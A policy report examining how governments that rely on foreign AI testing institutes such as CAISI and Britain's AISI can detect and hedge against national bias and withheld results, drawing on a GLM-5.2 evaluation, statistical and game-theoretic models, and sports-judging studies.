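# How states that rely on foreign AI evaluators can guard against national bias and withheld findings

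## What does a state depend on when it uses another country's AI tests?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. Some measure capabilities, such as whether the model can write working software or break into a computer. Others measure safeguards, the training and filters that should make a model refuse harmful requests. Since 2023, several governments have set up public institutes to test the most advanced models. This work requires specialists, a lot of computing power and, often, the cooperation of the company that built the model. Most governments lack enough of at least one of these, so their officials read what a foreign institute has published when deciding whether to buy a model for a ministry, restrict it, or prepare for the attacks it makes easier.

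In this report, a relying state is a government that uses another country's AI tests, and the home state is the country whose government runs or funds the institute that does the testing. The relying state faces two risks, home-state bias and strategic withholding. Home-state bias occurs when what the institute tests, how it tests or how it reports favours the home state's interests, whether or not this is deliberate. Strategic withholding occurs when the institute, for reasons of national interest, does not run a test, does not release the result, or releases it late or in part.

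### The institutes and their Network

The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reports. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) describes an executive order from around that time that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most of the institute's published work carries the name CAISI. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI).

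Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), along with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the ten members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator. China, which has several strong developers, is not a member.

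Members of the Network exchange methods, run occasional joint exercises and write guidance. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agreed after the San Diego meeting that evaluations should be transparent and in principle repeatable, but left open what evaluators should share. Their first guidance document, published in July 2026, is advice for third-party evaluators, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Nothing in the Network's published aims gives it power to make a member run a test or disclose a result. The two main institutes also have little formal power at home. Nobody in the US government or at the developers has a legal duty to heed CAISI, and AISI has no direct regulatory powers, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.

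Members also differ greatly in the AI developers they host and in their capacity to test. The United States hosts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Britain has the headquarters of Google DeepMind, whose parent company is American, while France and Canada have smaller developers in Mistral and Cohere. Yet Britain's AISI has almost six times the funding of America's CAISI and more than three times its staff, by Transformer's count. Comparable public figures for the other eight members are scarce. At the 2026 meeting, the French institute advised on what to test first when time, computing power, access and expertise run short, which suggests that even a member with its own developer faces these constraints. Kenya, which hosts no leading developer, probably relies on other countries' tests much more than it runs its own, though this is a guess based on the size of its AI sector, not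 on a published budget.

CAISI's officials are open about working for their own country. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) commits the agency to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, as well as for sound measurement science. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include guarding against unnecessary foreign regulation of American technologies and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Slides from NIST (2026) add the aim of shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI. That environment includes states that rely on CAISI's tests when deciding whether to regulate or buy an American model.

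None of this shows that a given CAISI result is wrong, since people with a stake in the answer can still measure carefully. AISI is also backed by a government, which presumably has an interest in staying on good enough terms with Washington to keep getting early access to American models. Readers can use an evaluator's stated purpose to infer which way any error would probably lean. Going through a real test helps show how much room for error there is.

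### One evaluation from start to finish

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a useful example because an American agency was judging a Chinese competitor and documented much of its method. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters, or "weights", and run it if they have enough computing power.

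**Choice of model.** The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and, as appropriate, publish the results. NIST's summary of the plan includes no equivalent instruction for American models, and CAISI's memoranda with American laboratories provide for sharing results in confidence. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some of them on unreleased models. Even if every test were flawless, publishing on these terms would tend to fill the public record with the weaknesses of Chinese models. Outsiders can see that pattern in the published results, but they have no list of the models CAISI tested without publishing its findings.

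**Access.** CAISI needed nobody's permission to test GLM-5.2. Its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on their own cloud servers. Another institute could repeat this and would have a fair chance of discovering a faulty set-up. The American models in the comparison are closed, so the developer keeps the weights and testers send their questions over the internet. To test a closed model before its public release, an institute needs pre-deployment access, which developers grant by voluntary agreement.

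A developer's home government can press it to withhold models from foreign testers. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that US officials told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's AISI until US authorities had cleared them. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* reports that the US had dropped the demand by October 2026. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's staff know when they haven't received a model, but officials in a third country who only read AISI's reports may not.

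**Choice of benchmark.** A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. CAISI reported nine for capability, and they give very different impressions of GLM-5.2:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
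| PortBench | rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 trails OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on one software benchmark and by 36 on another. An evaluator could make the Chinese model look nearly level or far behind by choosing which of these accurate scores to report.

PortBench is a held-out benchmark that CAISI wrote and keeps private. Keeping it private makes sense because developers may have trained their models on public tasks, knowingly or not, which inflates the scores. CAISI used an "uncontaminated" benchmark of its own, apparently PortBench, to dispute Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 ranked between two recent Anthropic models at coding. But a private task set that happened to suit American models for some other reason would produce the same gap in scores, and an outsider could not tell which explanation was correct. Companies from the evaluator's home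 state may also write the tests. Scale AI, an American firm, published a chemistry benchmark through a partnership with the institute in October 2026, as reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

**Elicitation** is the prompting, tools and settings that testers use to bring out what a model can do. For the three mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a short prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. With it, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5 and 98.6, roughly level with the American models. A partisan tester could have dropped the prompt for GLM-5.2 alone, which would have put the model clearly behind without falsifying any results. CAISI disclosed the difference the prompt made and checked its set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores.

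The direction in which a home state would want to skew results depends on the test. When testers make little effort to draw out a model's full abilities, they make a foreign rival look weak, or make a domestic model look harmless in a test of cyberattack skills. Outsiders can detect this if the test settings are public and they can rerun the test on the model. If the model is closed and unreleased, they have to trust that the testers made enough effort.

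**Scoring** depends on choices the evaluator makes. On ExploitBench, where models build attacks on known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, CAISI gave partial credit across 16 markers of progress; an all-or-nothing rule would have produced different scores. In the safeguard tests, another AI model judged whether a reply fully complied with a harmful request. CAISI also acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, in the software around the model and in how much text the model may produce. If these differences lower every model's score equally, the ranking stays the same, but a reader needs another evaluator's scores to check whether they do.

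CAISI then combined benchmarks into a single scale with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. On this scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400). If one model has even odds of solving a task, a model 400 points higher would solve it about ten times in eleven. The size of the lead depends on which tasks are included, and a reader who has only the chart cannot remove tasks and recalculate it.

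A state that uses another country's AI tests depends on how the evaluator chooses and configures the comparison models. CAISI's main results table compares GLM-5.2 with one other Chinese model and three American ones. In the capability tests, CAISI ran the American models without their system-level safeguards, the filters a company adds around a model, so that refusals would not lower the scores. In the safeguard tests, it ran American models with those filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights, without any filters that Z.ai may apply on its own service. Each decision is defensible, since people who download GLM-5.2 get it without a company's filters. But together the results show American models at their most capable and at their best guarded, a combination the public cannot get in one product. CAISI explains this in an appendix, but a minister who reads only the summary will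 probably miss it.

A state that uses another country's AI tests depends on how the evaluator words the results. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, and it described the same numbers in two ways, both fair. In the full text, it wrote that the model "lags behind the U.S. frontier". The shorter public notice, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), left that phrase out and led with the finding that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

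CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the best American model ahead on almost all of them. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. No benchmark measures whether such reliance is dangerous. Slanted wording is the easiest kind of bias for an outsider to spot, provided the evaluator also publishes the results tables.

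A state that relies on another country's AI tests depends on that country's government to release the results. CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July and NIST released it on 17 July. The full document is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it after the assessment was finished. A nine-day gap isn't suspicious in itself, but release is the stage where a government has the most control and outsiders see the least. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing assessments while its internal testing went on. If a report is never released, a relying state has no dates to compare and may not know that the report exists.

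### Why a cure for bias may not cure silence

Suppose the leading AI developer in an invented country, Northland, competes with one in Southland. Northland's institute tests both companies' models for their ability to help with fraud. Its staff spend two weeks refining prompts for the Southland model and an afternoon on prompts for the Northland model. They publish success rates of 45% for the Southland model and 20% for the Northland model, when equal effort would have produced about 45% for each. A state that relies on the institute's tests reads the report and buys the Northland model for its tax office. The results show home-state bias, even if the staff did less work on the Northland model only because they ran out of time.

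Now suppose the same institute discovers that the Northland model can find serious flaws in the control software of the relying state's power stations. Northland's intelligence service wants to keep those flaws secret for its own use, so the institute publishes nothing. This is strategic withholding. Officials in the relying state cannot tell whether the institute found a problem, found none, or never looked.

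A second institute that put equal effort into both models would expose the lopsided fraud figures, because the relying state could compare the two institutes' results. A published record of the prompts might do the same. Neither would help much with the power stations, because the relying state has no figure to compare and no method to inspect. A second institute would be useful there only if it had access to the model, thought of the same test, and had a government willing to let it publish. A rule that forced Northland to release every result would reveal the power station finding, but it would not correct the fraud figures.

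National bias and withheld findings can overlap. If an institute publishes only accurate results but withholds those that don't suit its government, its published results will be biased as a whole even though each report is sound. In practice, a state that relies on the institute needs to have results that it can check.

Some secrecy has nothing to do with national advantage. The Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but still wants evaluators to withhold sensitive details, such as datasets on chemical, biological or cyber threats, because publishing them could help attackers and spoil the tests. That is reasonable, but a government with worse motives would give the same explanation, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

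A state that relies on foreign AI tests can hedge, which means limiting the harm it would suffer if one of its sources were biased or withheld findings. It can use several institutes at once, so that no single government's bias or silence determines its conclusions. It can use joint tests, in which two or more institutes work on the same model and each sees some of how the others reached their results. It can second employees to a foreign institute, placing them there for a fixed time while remaining their employer. It can also give weight to a result only when the institute has published enough about its methods for someone else to check it.

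## When does adding evaluators cancel national bias?

Reading reports from several institutes is the easiest of these hedges, because a relying state doesn't need anyone's permission. How much the extra reports help depends on what kind of error they contain.

### Four parts of a test result

Suppose that several institutes measure how often the same AI model succeeds at the same kind of fraud task. Each institute's result is the sum of four parts:

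*result = true value + shared bias + own bias + noise*

Shared bias is systematic error that all the institutes have in common, for instance from using the same benchmark with a faulty answer key. Own bias is systematic error particular to one institute. Noise is error due to chance, such as which tasks were in the test or whether the model happened to solve a hard one on that attempt. Home-state bias can be either shared bias or own bias, depending on how many of the home states want the same thing.

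Averaging results from *n* institutes divides the noise by √*n* if the noise in each result is unrelated to the noise in the others, so four institutes halve it and sixteen cut it to a quarter. The institutes' own biases cancel only if they point in different directions, and they cancel completely only if the positive and negative biases add up to zero. Averaging does not reduce shared bias, however many results the state includes.

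Say the true success rate is 40%. Three institutes from allied countries test the model, and each understates the rate by 6 points because their governments would all like the model to sell. Each result also has noise of 3 points, which is about what an institute would get from trying 270 tasks once each. (Noise here means the standard deviation, so about two-thirds of an institute's results would fall within 3 points of its usual figure.)

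An official who reads one report will see a figure of around 34%. Using the usual rule of thumb of two standard deviations either way, the range is 28–40%, which barely includes the true figure. An official who averages all three reports still gets about 34%, but the noise falls to 1.7 points (3 divided by √3) and the range narrows to roughly 30.5–37.5%. This range excludes the true figure, so the official is now more confident in a wrong answer. Comparing the reports wouldn't reveal the bias either, because the highest and lowest would typically be about 5 points apart, just as they would be if all three institutes were unbiased.

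The noise might fall even less than that. If the three institutes use the same 270 tasks, and those tasks happen to be unusually hard for this model, all three results will be too low.

### Mean or median?

Changing who is on the panel can reduce bias more than enlarging the panel. The table below ignores noise and shows the result an official would get from different sets of three institutes. In it, an allied institute understates the rate by 6 points, a neutral one gets it right, and an opposed one overstates it by 6 points.

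| Institutes | Results | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| three allies | 34, 34, 34 | 34 | 34 |
| two allies, one neutral | 34, 34, 40 | 36 | 34 |
| two allies, one opposed | 34, 34, 46 | 38 | 34 |
| one ally, one neutral, one opposed | 34, 40, 46 | 40 | 40 |
| one ally, two neutral | 34, 40, 40 | 38 | 40 |

Replacing one ally with a neutral institute moves the mean a third of the way to the truth, and replacing it with an opposed institute moves it two-thirds of the way. The median, which is the middle result, doesn't move in either case because two of the three results are still 34%. (With noise, the median would average about 35.7% in the row with two allies and one opposed institute, since the middle result would usually be the higher of the two allies'.)

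People often recommend the median because one extreme result can't move it far, as the last row shows. But it works only if most of the institutes are sound or the biases fall evenly on either side of the truth. The mean can be right without a sound majority, but only if the overstatements and understatements add up to the same amount. If the opposed institute in the third row overstated the rate by 12 points, the mean would be exactly 40%, by luck. If it overstated the rate by 30 points, the mean would be 46%, as far from the truth as the allies' results were.

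Much of the error in the third row comes from counting two allies as separate sources. An official who first averaged the allies' figures, then averaged the result with the opposed institute's figure, would get 40%. This assumes that the official knows which institutes are allied and that both camps exaggerate equally.

It also matters which interests the countries share. Northland and Southland, the invented rivals from the earlier fraud example, disagree about whose model is better. But both sell AI, and both might prefer that the relying state not worry too much about AI-assisted fraud in general. If so, reading both institutes' reports would help the state rank the two models, but the reported fraud rates would be too low for both.

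In most real cases, evaluators' biases are probably somewhere between identical and unrelated. Suppose officials expect a typical institute to be off by 6 points in a direction they can't predict. If the institutes' biases are unrelated, averaging ten of them (the number of members in the Network) cuts the expected error from bias to 1.9 points. If the biases have a correlation of 0.5, meaning they tend to go together but not always, averaging ten institutes leaves an error of 4.4 points. Averaging three would leave 4.9, and no number of institutes would bring it below 4.2. A state that already relies on three such institutes would do better to look for one with different loyalties than for seven more like the first three.

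Even a perfectly balanced panel can be wrong if its members use the same faulty benchmark. If the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the tasks, so that correct answers to them never pass, every institute will record 36% where it should have found 40%, before adding its own bias. The mean and median of the allied, neutral and opposed institutes' results would then both be 36%. Choosing institutes with different loyalties doesn't correct this error, but using different tests might.

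### Advisers who want something

So far bias has been a fixed quantity. If officials knew that an institute's results were 6 points too low, they could add the 6 points back. But a government that wants to sell its models can respond to what its customers do, and an institute that expected officials to add 6 points might lower its result by 12. Economists model this as taking advice from experts who have a stake in the decision. Their conclusions depend a lot on whether the listener can check the experts' claims.

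Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found only partial support for the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties can leave things out, but the listener can verify anything they do present. A listener who understands the subject, knows what each party wants and thinks strategically may not need competition. Competition is not generally enough for a listener who lacks that knowledge or skill, and the most relevant exception here is when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

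Evaluators with opposing interests would help because, whichever way officials are wrong, one evaluator has a reason to correct them. Suppose officials believe that Northland's model succeeds at fraud 30% of the time. If the true rate is 40%, Southland's institute gains by proving it, and if the true rate is 20%, Northland's does. If Southland's institute were replaced with one from an ally of Northland, neither institute would have a reason to show that the officials' estimate is too low. The argument holds only if both institutes have the evidence and the officials can check it.

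*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) applies to cases where officials can't check anything the evaluators tell them. It studies experts who know the truth perfectly but can offer only their word. A single biased expert withholds a lot, because the listener would not believe an exact figure that the expert is always tempted to nudge. Only vaguer statements, such as "high" or "low", remain credible. Consulting two experts in turn is never better than consulting one if both are biased in the same direction, but it always is if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, a single round of advice doesn't bring out the whole truth, though an extended debate in which the experts can rebut each other may do so.

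Allied institutes help less in Krishna and Morgan's model than in the error model, where a third allied institute at least reduced the noise, because Krishna and Morgan's experts make no mistakes. Real institutes do make mistakes, so a second allied institute is worth having as a check on errors of competence, but it offers little protection against a bias that its government shares. A relying state could apply the result about rebuttal simply by sending each of two opposed institutes the other's report and asking for a written reply.

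Consulting several experts can also help when their interests are not opposed. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) studied a listener who needs to learn more than one thing and cannot verify what the experts say. He found that with two or more experts, full disclosure is generally possible, however large the conflict of interest.

Suppose the relying state wants to know how well a Northland model commits fraud and how well it finds flaws in industrial software. Northland's government wants the fraud figure to look low because that helps sales, but it has no stake in the software figure. Its ally Westland wants the software figure to look low because its spies use such flaws, but it has no sales to protect. Although both institutes want to play down a danger, the state can get the truth by believing only Westland about fraud and only Northland about software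 flaws.

Biases don't need to line up this neatly with the questions. If the two figures are the axes of a map, each institute's bias is an arrow showing which way it would like to push the state's conclusion. An institute that can move the conclusion only at right angles to its arrow can't bring it closer to the outcome it wants, so it has no reason to lie. The state can therefore let each institute settle only the part of the answer that lies at right angles to its own arrow. As long as the two arrows don't lie on the same line, the two parts together fix both figures. An earlier version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* gives this as a sufficient condition, provided that the experts report simultaneously and that their dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their preferred outcome.

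Oddly, two institutes with exactly opposite biases fail the condition, because their arrows lie on one line. A ministry is unlikely to carry out the full procedure. It would have to know the direction of each government's interests quite precisely, and the institutes would have to know the truth and report before reading each other's work. But a rough version seems sensible, in which the ministry gives an institute most weight on the questions where its government has least to gain.

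Having more advisers can also make things worse. In a model by Thordal-Le Quement, a listener pays to consult experts one after another without knowing which of them are biased. A biased expert has a reason to imitate an unbiased one, so that the listener feels satisfied and stops asking. As a result, the listener can end up worse off when more experts are available or when consulting them becomes cheaper. A relying state is somewhat exposed to this problem if it reads reports only until it finds one it trusts. Deciding beforehand to read all of them reduces that exposure.

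### How judges from different countries behave

These models predict what self-interested experts would do, but they don't show whether real people from different countries offset one another's bias or go along with it. Winter sports provide unusually good evidence on this because several judges mark the same performance, and the published results have often shown which judge gave which mark.

*Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz, 2006) compared the marks that judges gave their compatriots with the marks other judges gave the same athletes. It found favouritism in both ski jumping and figure skating, and signs that judges adjusted it to the stakes and to how closely people were watching. It also examined how the rest of the panel marked these athletes, and *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) presents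 those results in plainer terms. In ski jumping, the other four judges marked an athlete very slightly lower when a compatriot was on the panel, which left the athlete no better or worse off. In figure skating, the other judges marked the athlete higher, and their marks accounted for most of the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel. Skaters even benefited from having compatriots on the panels of other events, as one would expect if judges were trading votes.

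He attributes the contrast partly to who picks the judges. The international ski federation chose judges for the Olympics and tended to pick the least biased, while national skating federations chose their own and tended to send the most biased. Ski-jumping judges therefore restrained their bias at lesser events, where favouritism might lose them an Olympic place, whereas skating judges were more biased at lesser events than at major ones.

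The finding that judges favour compatriots has held up better than the finding that their colleagues correct for it. In *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski studied ski jumping at the World Cup, World Championships and Olympics from 2010/11 to 2016/17. They confirmed that judges favour compatriots, and found that judges from more corrupt countries do so more. But they did not find that the other judges marked an athlete differently when the athlete's compatriot was on the panel. The sport may have changed, or the original effect, which was tiny, may have been partly chance. Either way, a state that relies on foreign evaluators shouldn't count on neutral institutes to make up for a biased one.

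These biases are small in points, but so are the differences between competitors. Science Norway reports a bias of 0.22 points for Russian judges in ski jumping, where marks for the same jump typically vary by about 0.3. Amsterdam Business School's *Do preferences rather than performance decide who becomes an Olympic champion?* (2022) puts the bias at 0.3 points or more and estimates that it could change almost 20% of final rankings. Other researchers who studied World Cup results think the bias is too small to matter much.

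After a figure skating judging scandal at the 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge gave which mark and began discarding the marks of three of the twelve judges at random. Supporters argued that anonymity would make vote trading harder, since a judge could promise a favour and secretly break the promise, while opponents objected that outsiders could no longer catch biased judges. Zitzewitz found that national bias became about 20% larger after the change. The increase wasn't statistically significant, and the union changed the scoring rules and panel size in the same period, so this is weak evidence that secrecy made judges more biased, though better evidence that it failed to fix the problem. For AI testing, the equivalent would be several institutes publishing one pooled score without revealing what each of them found, and a relying state would have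 good reason to object.

A more common remedy is trimming, or dropping the highest and lowest marks and averaging the rest. With three judges, this is the same as taking the median. Trimming reduces a biased judge's influence but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose five honest marks would be 86, 87, 88, 89 and 90, which gives a trimmed mean of 88. If the judge who would have given 86 gives 95 instead, the panel drops the 95, but the 90 now counts and the 87 doesn't, so the trimmed mean rises to 89. Without trimming, the mean would have risen by 1.8 points.

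In *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) tested whether trimming also makes judges mark more honestly. They studied freeski halfpipe, where athletes perform tricks on skis and judges mark each run out of 100. Until 2018, five judges marked each run and all five marks counted. From the 2018/19 season, there were usually six judges, and the published results showed the highest and lowest marks crossed out. Using 29,383 marks for 5,305 runs, the economists compared each judge's mark for a compatriot with the other marks for the same run, adjusting for how strict each judge was in each season.

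Before the change, judges scored compatriots 0.365 points higher than their colleagues did. Afterwards the difference was 0.125 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Judges also became less likely to give a compatriot the highest mark on the panel. In men's events, this happened in 28.1% of runs before the change (20% expected by chance) and 19.4% after it (16.7% expected by chance).

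This result is encouraging, but the abstract overstates it. The bias was statistically significant before the change and insignificant after it, but that doesn't make the reduction itself significant. The estimated reduction of 0.240 has a standard error of 0.168, so it could well be chance. The reduction was large and significant in men's finals (from 0.635 to 0.105) and almost absent in women's finals (from 0.477 to 0.468). Krumer and colleagues show that the move to six judges could explain a fall of at most 20%, compared with the 66% they found overall. Soon afterwards, the organisers also introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between judges' marks, which may have had some effect.

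Trimming also discards some honest, informative marks. Zitzewitz concluded that both ski jumping and figure skating dropped too many marks, and he told The Christian Science Monitor that "while excluding extremes looks good, it may come at a real cost". He suggests that heavy trimming may even have encouraged vote trading in skating, presumably because a judge who can't change the result alone needs partners. Trimming would also be risky for a state that reads mostly allied institutes. In the earlier example with two allies and one opposed institute, it removes the only source that would have raised the result.

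### Where AI institutes are unlike judges

Unlike a skating judge, who has to give a mark, an AI institute can decline to test a model or keep the result to itself, so a mean or median covers only the results that governments choose to release. Judges also watch the same performance and mark it on the same scale, while institutes may test different versions of a model, on different tasks, with different amounts of elicitation. A 6-point gap between two institutes' scores may therefore have nothing to do with nationality.

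Sports judging also provides far more evidence than AI testing. It took 13,695 marks to establish the pre-trimming bias in freeski. Biases in AI testing could be much larger and so easier to detect, but not from a handful of reports. Suppose that one institute favours its home state's models by 6 points relative to foreign ones, that a second institute is neutral, and that each result has 3 points of noise. Using the sports researchers' method, a relying state would take one home-state model and one foreign model, calculate the gap between the two institutes' results for each, and subtract one gap from the other. This combines four results, so the noise is 6 points, as large as the bias itself. For an 80% chance of detecting the bias, the state would need about eight such pairs, or sixteen models that both institutes had tested in the same way.

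A bias that all evaluators share can be easier to detect in AI testing than in ski jumping. Nobody knows the true value of a ski jump, so researchers can measure a judge's bias only against the other judges, and they can't detect a bias that the whole panel shares. With an open-weight model, a relying state or a university it trusts can repeat part of a test and compare the answer with every institute's result.

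The way evaluators are appointed is less reassuring. Each government sets up its own AI institute, much as the skating federations chose their own judges. No international body picks the least biased institutes the way the ski federation picked its judges. Governments also have plenty to trade with one another. The US government's temporary hold on British access to new American models probably didn't make British officials more willing to correct an American bias.

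For a relying state that already reads American and British reports, adding another close ally's institute would mostly reduce noise. An institute from a rival, or from a country with no large developer, would be more useful. A Chinese institute is the obvious candidate to have the opposite bias about American models, but it would have to test those models on the same questions and publish its findings.

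## Do institutes from different countries reach different verdicts on the same model?

If an institute favours its home state, its verdict on a model should differ from that of a foreign institute that tested the same model. This is hard to check because few models have public results from more than one government. The best evidence is a set of estimates of how many months Chinese models trail the leading American ones. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) says the biggest disagreement in AI security is over how fast China is catching up. An American official might want a long estimate because it helps to sell American models, or a short one because it helps to argue for tighter controls on chip exports.

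### How many months behind?

To estimate a lag, an evaluator usually finds an older American model that performs about as well as the new Chinese one, then counts the months between their releases.

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks covering cyberattack skills, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, so CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind leading American models. CAISI also used 16 benchmarks to place 35 models on a single scale and found roughly the same gap between the American and Chinese trends. DeepSeek had chosen its own benchmarks and rated V4 Pro level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

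CAISI gives no margin of error for the eight months, but its scores allow a rough estimate. V4 Pro scored 800, with a 95% interval of 28 points either way, and GPT-5.5, which came out the same week, scored 1260. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the best American models gained 460 points in eight and a half months, or about 54 a month. At that rate, the 28-point error equals about two weeks either way, or three if GPT-5's score has a similar error.

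The choice of benchmarks matters much more than that. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks (all three in mathematics and one in science), came within a point on a fifth, and trailed by 5 to 17 points on the other four. A ministry could fairly call V4 Pro two months behind if it wanted a model for teaching mathematics, but not if it wanted one for programming.

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, compared V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with closed models on cyberattack skills alone. In one test, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. In the other, models had to break into simulated computer networks and work their way through them unaided. The attack on the network that AISI describes in most detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI averaged ten runs for each model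 on that network.

AISI's main finding is that the two Chinese models trail by four to seven months, but one of its own tests implies a lag of more than seven months for V4 Pro. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models for cyberattacks even when it was new. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

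*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) adds an estimate for GLM-5.2 from outside government. It matches the model with GPT-5.4, using an index of general ability from the company Artificial Analysis. The table shows all the estimates for the two models.

| Model | Evaluator | Test | Performs like | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | its own selection | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 |
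| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | simulated network | below Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | five fields | GPT-5 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb | general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | all benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
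| GLM-5.2 | AISI | simulated network | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a US non-profit research group, estimated a shorter lag, with the best open-weight models trailing closed ones by an average of four months since January. The strongest open-weight models in that period, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, were Chinese. But we can infer little from the estimate about the two models in the table, because Epoch had no index score for V4 Pro and Z.ai hadn't yet released GLM-5.2.

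Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index and repeats the calculation on random resamples of the scores. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, a lenient test that gave an average lag of four months. The average rose to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score. The gap on the index averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

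### Is any of the difference national?

The American government's figure of eight months and the British government's four to seven do not necessarily conflict, because the two institutes asked different questions. The figures do differ in the direction one would expect if CAISI wanted Chinese models to look weak. Only one pair of rows in the table covers the same model and subject, GLM-5.2's cyberattack skills on benchmark tasks, and there both institutes matched the model with Opus 4.6.

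The lag CAISI measured for GLM-5.2 also depended on the subject. The same staff found a lag of four months for cyberattacks and six months for all subjects together. If V4 Pro's lag was also two months shorter for cyberattacks, CAISI's overall figure of eight months would correspond to about six months for cyberattacks, which is within AISI's range.

The gap between CAISI's and Epoch's figures is harder to blame on nationality, since both organizations are American. Part of it probably comes from private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks to measure how much earlier a closed model had first reached each score that an open-weight model reached. Open-weight models were 4–6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on the eight private ones. The results since mid-2024 were almost the same for Chinese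 models alone. Epoch's figures of four and six months match the public range. CAISI's figure, based on nine benchmarks of which two were private, is at the bottom of the private range.

The usual explanation is that developers of open-weight models train them more heavily for public tests, which would make the longer lag more accurate. Epoch says its figure may be too low for this reason. But the LessWrong post points out that some private benchmarks may inflate American models' scores. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and developers of closed models may have seen tasks from the ARC-AGI tests when evaluators sent them over the internet. Testers also often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies to keep test questions private, and a faulty set-up at those companies can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this last problem by running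 V4 Pro on its own servers and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

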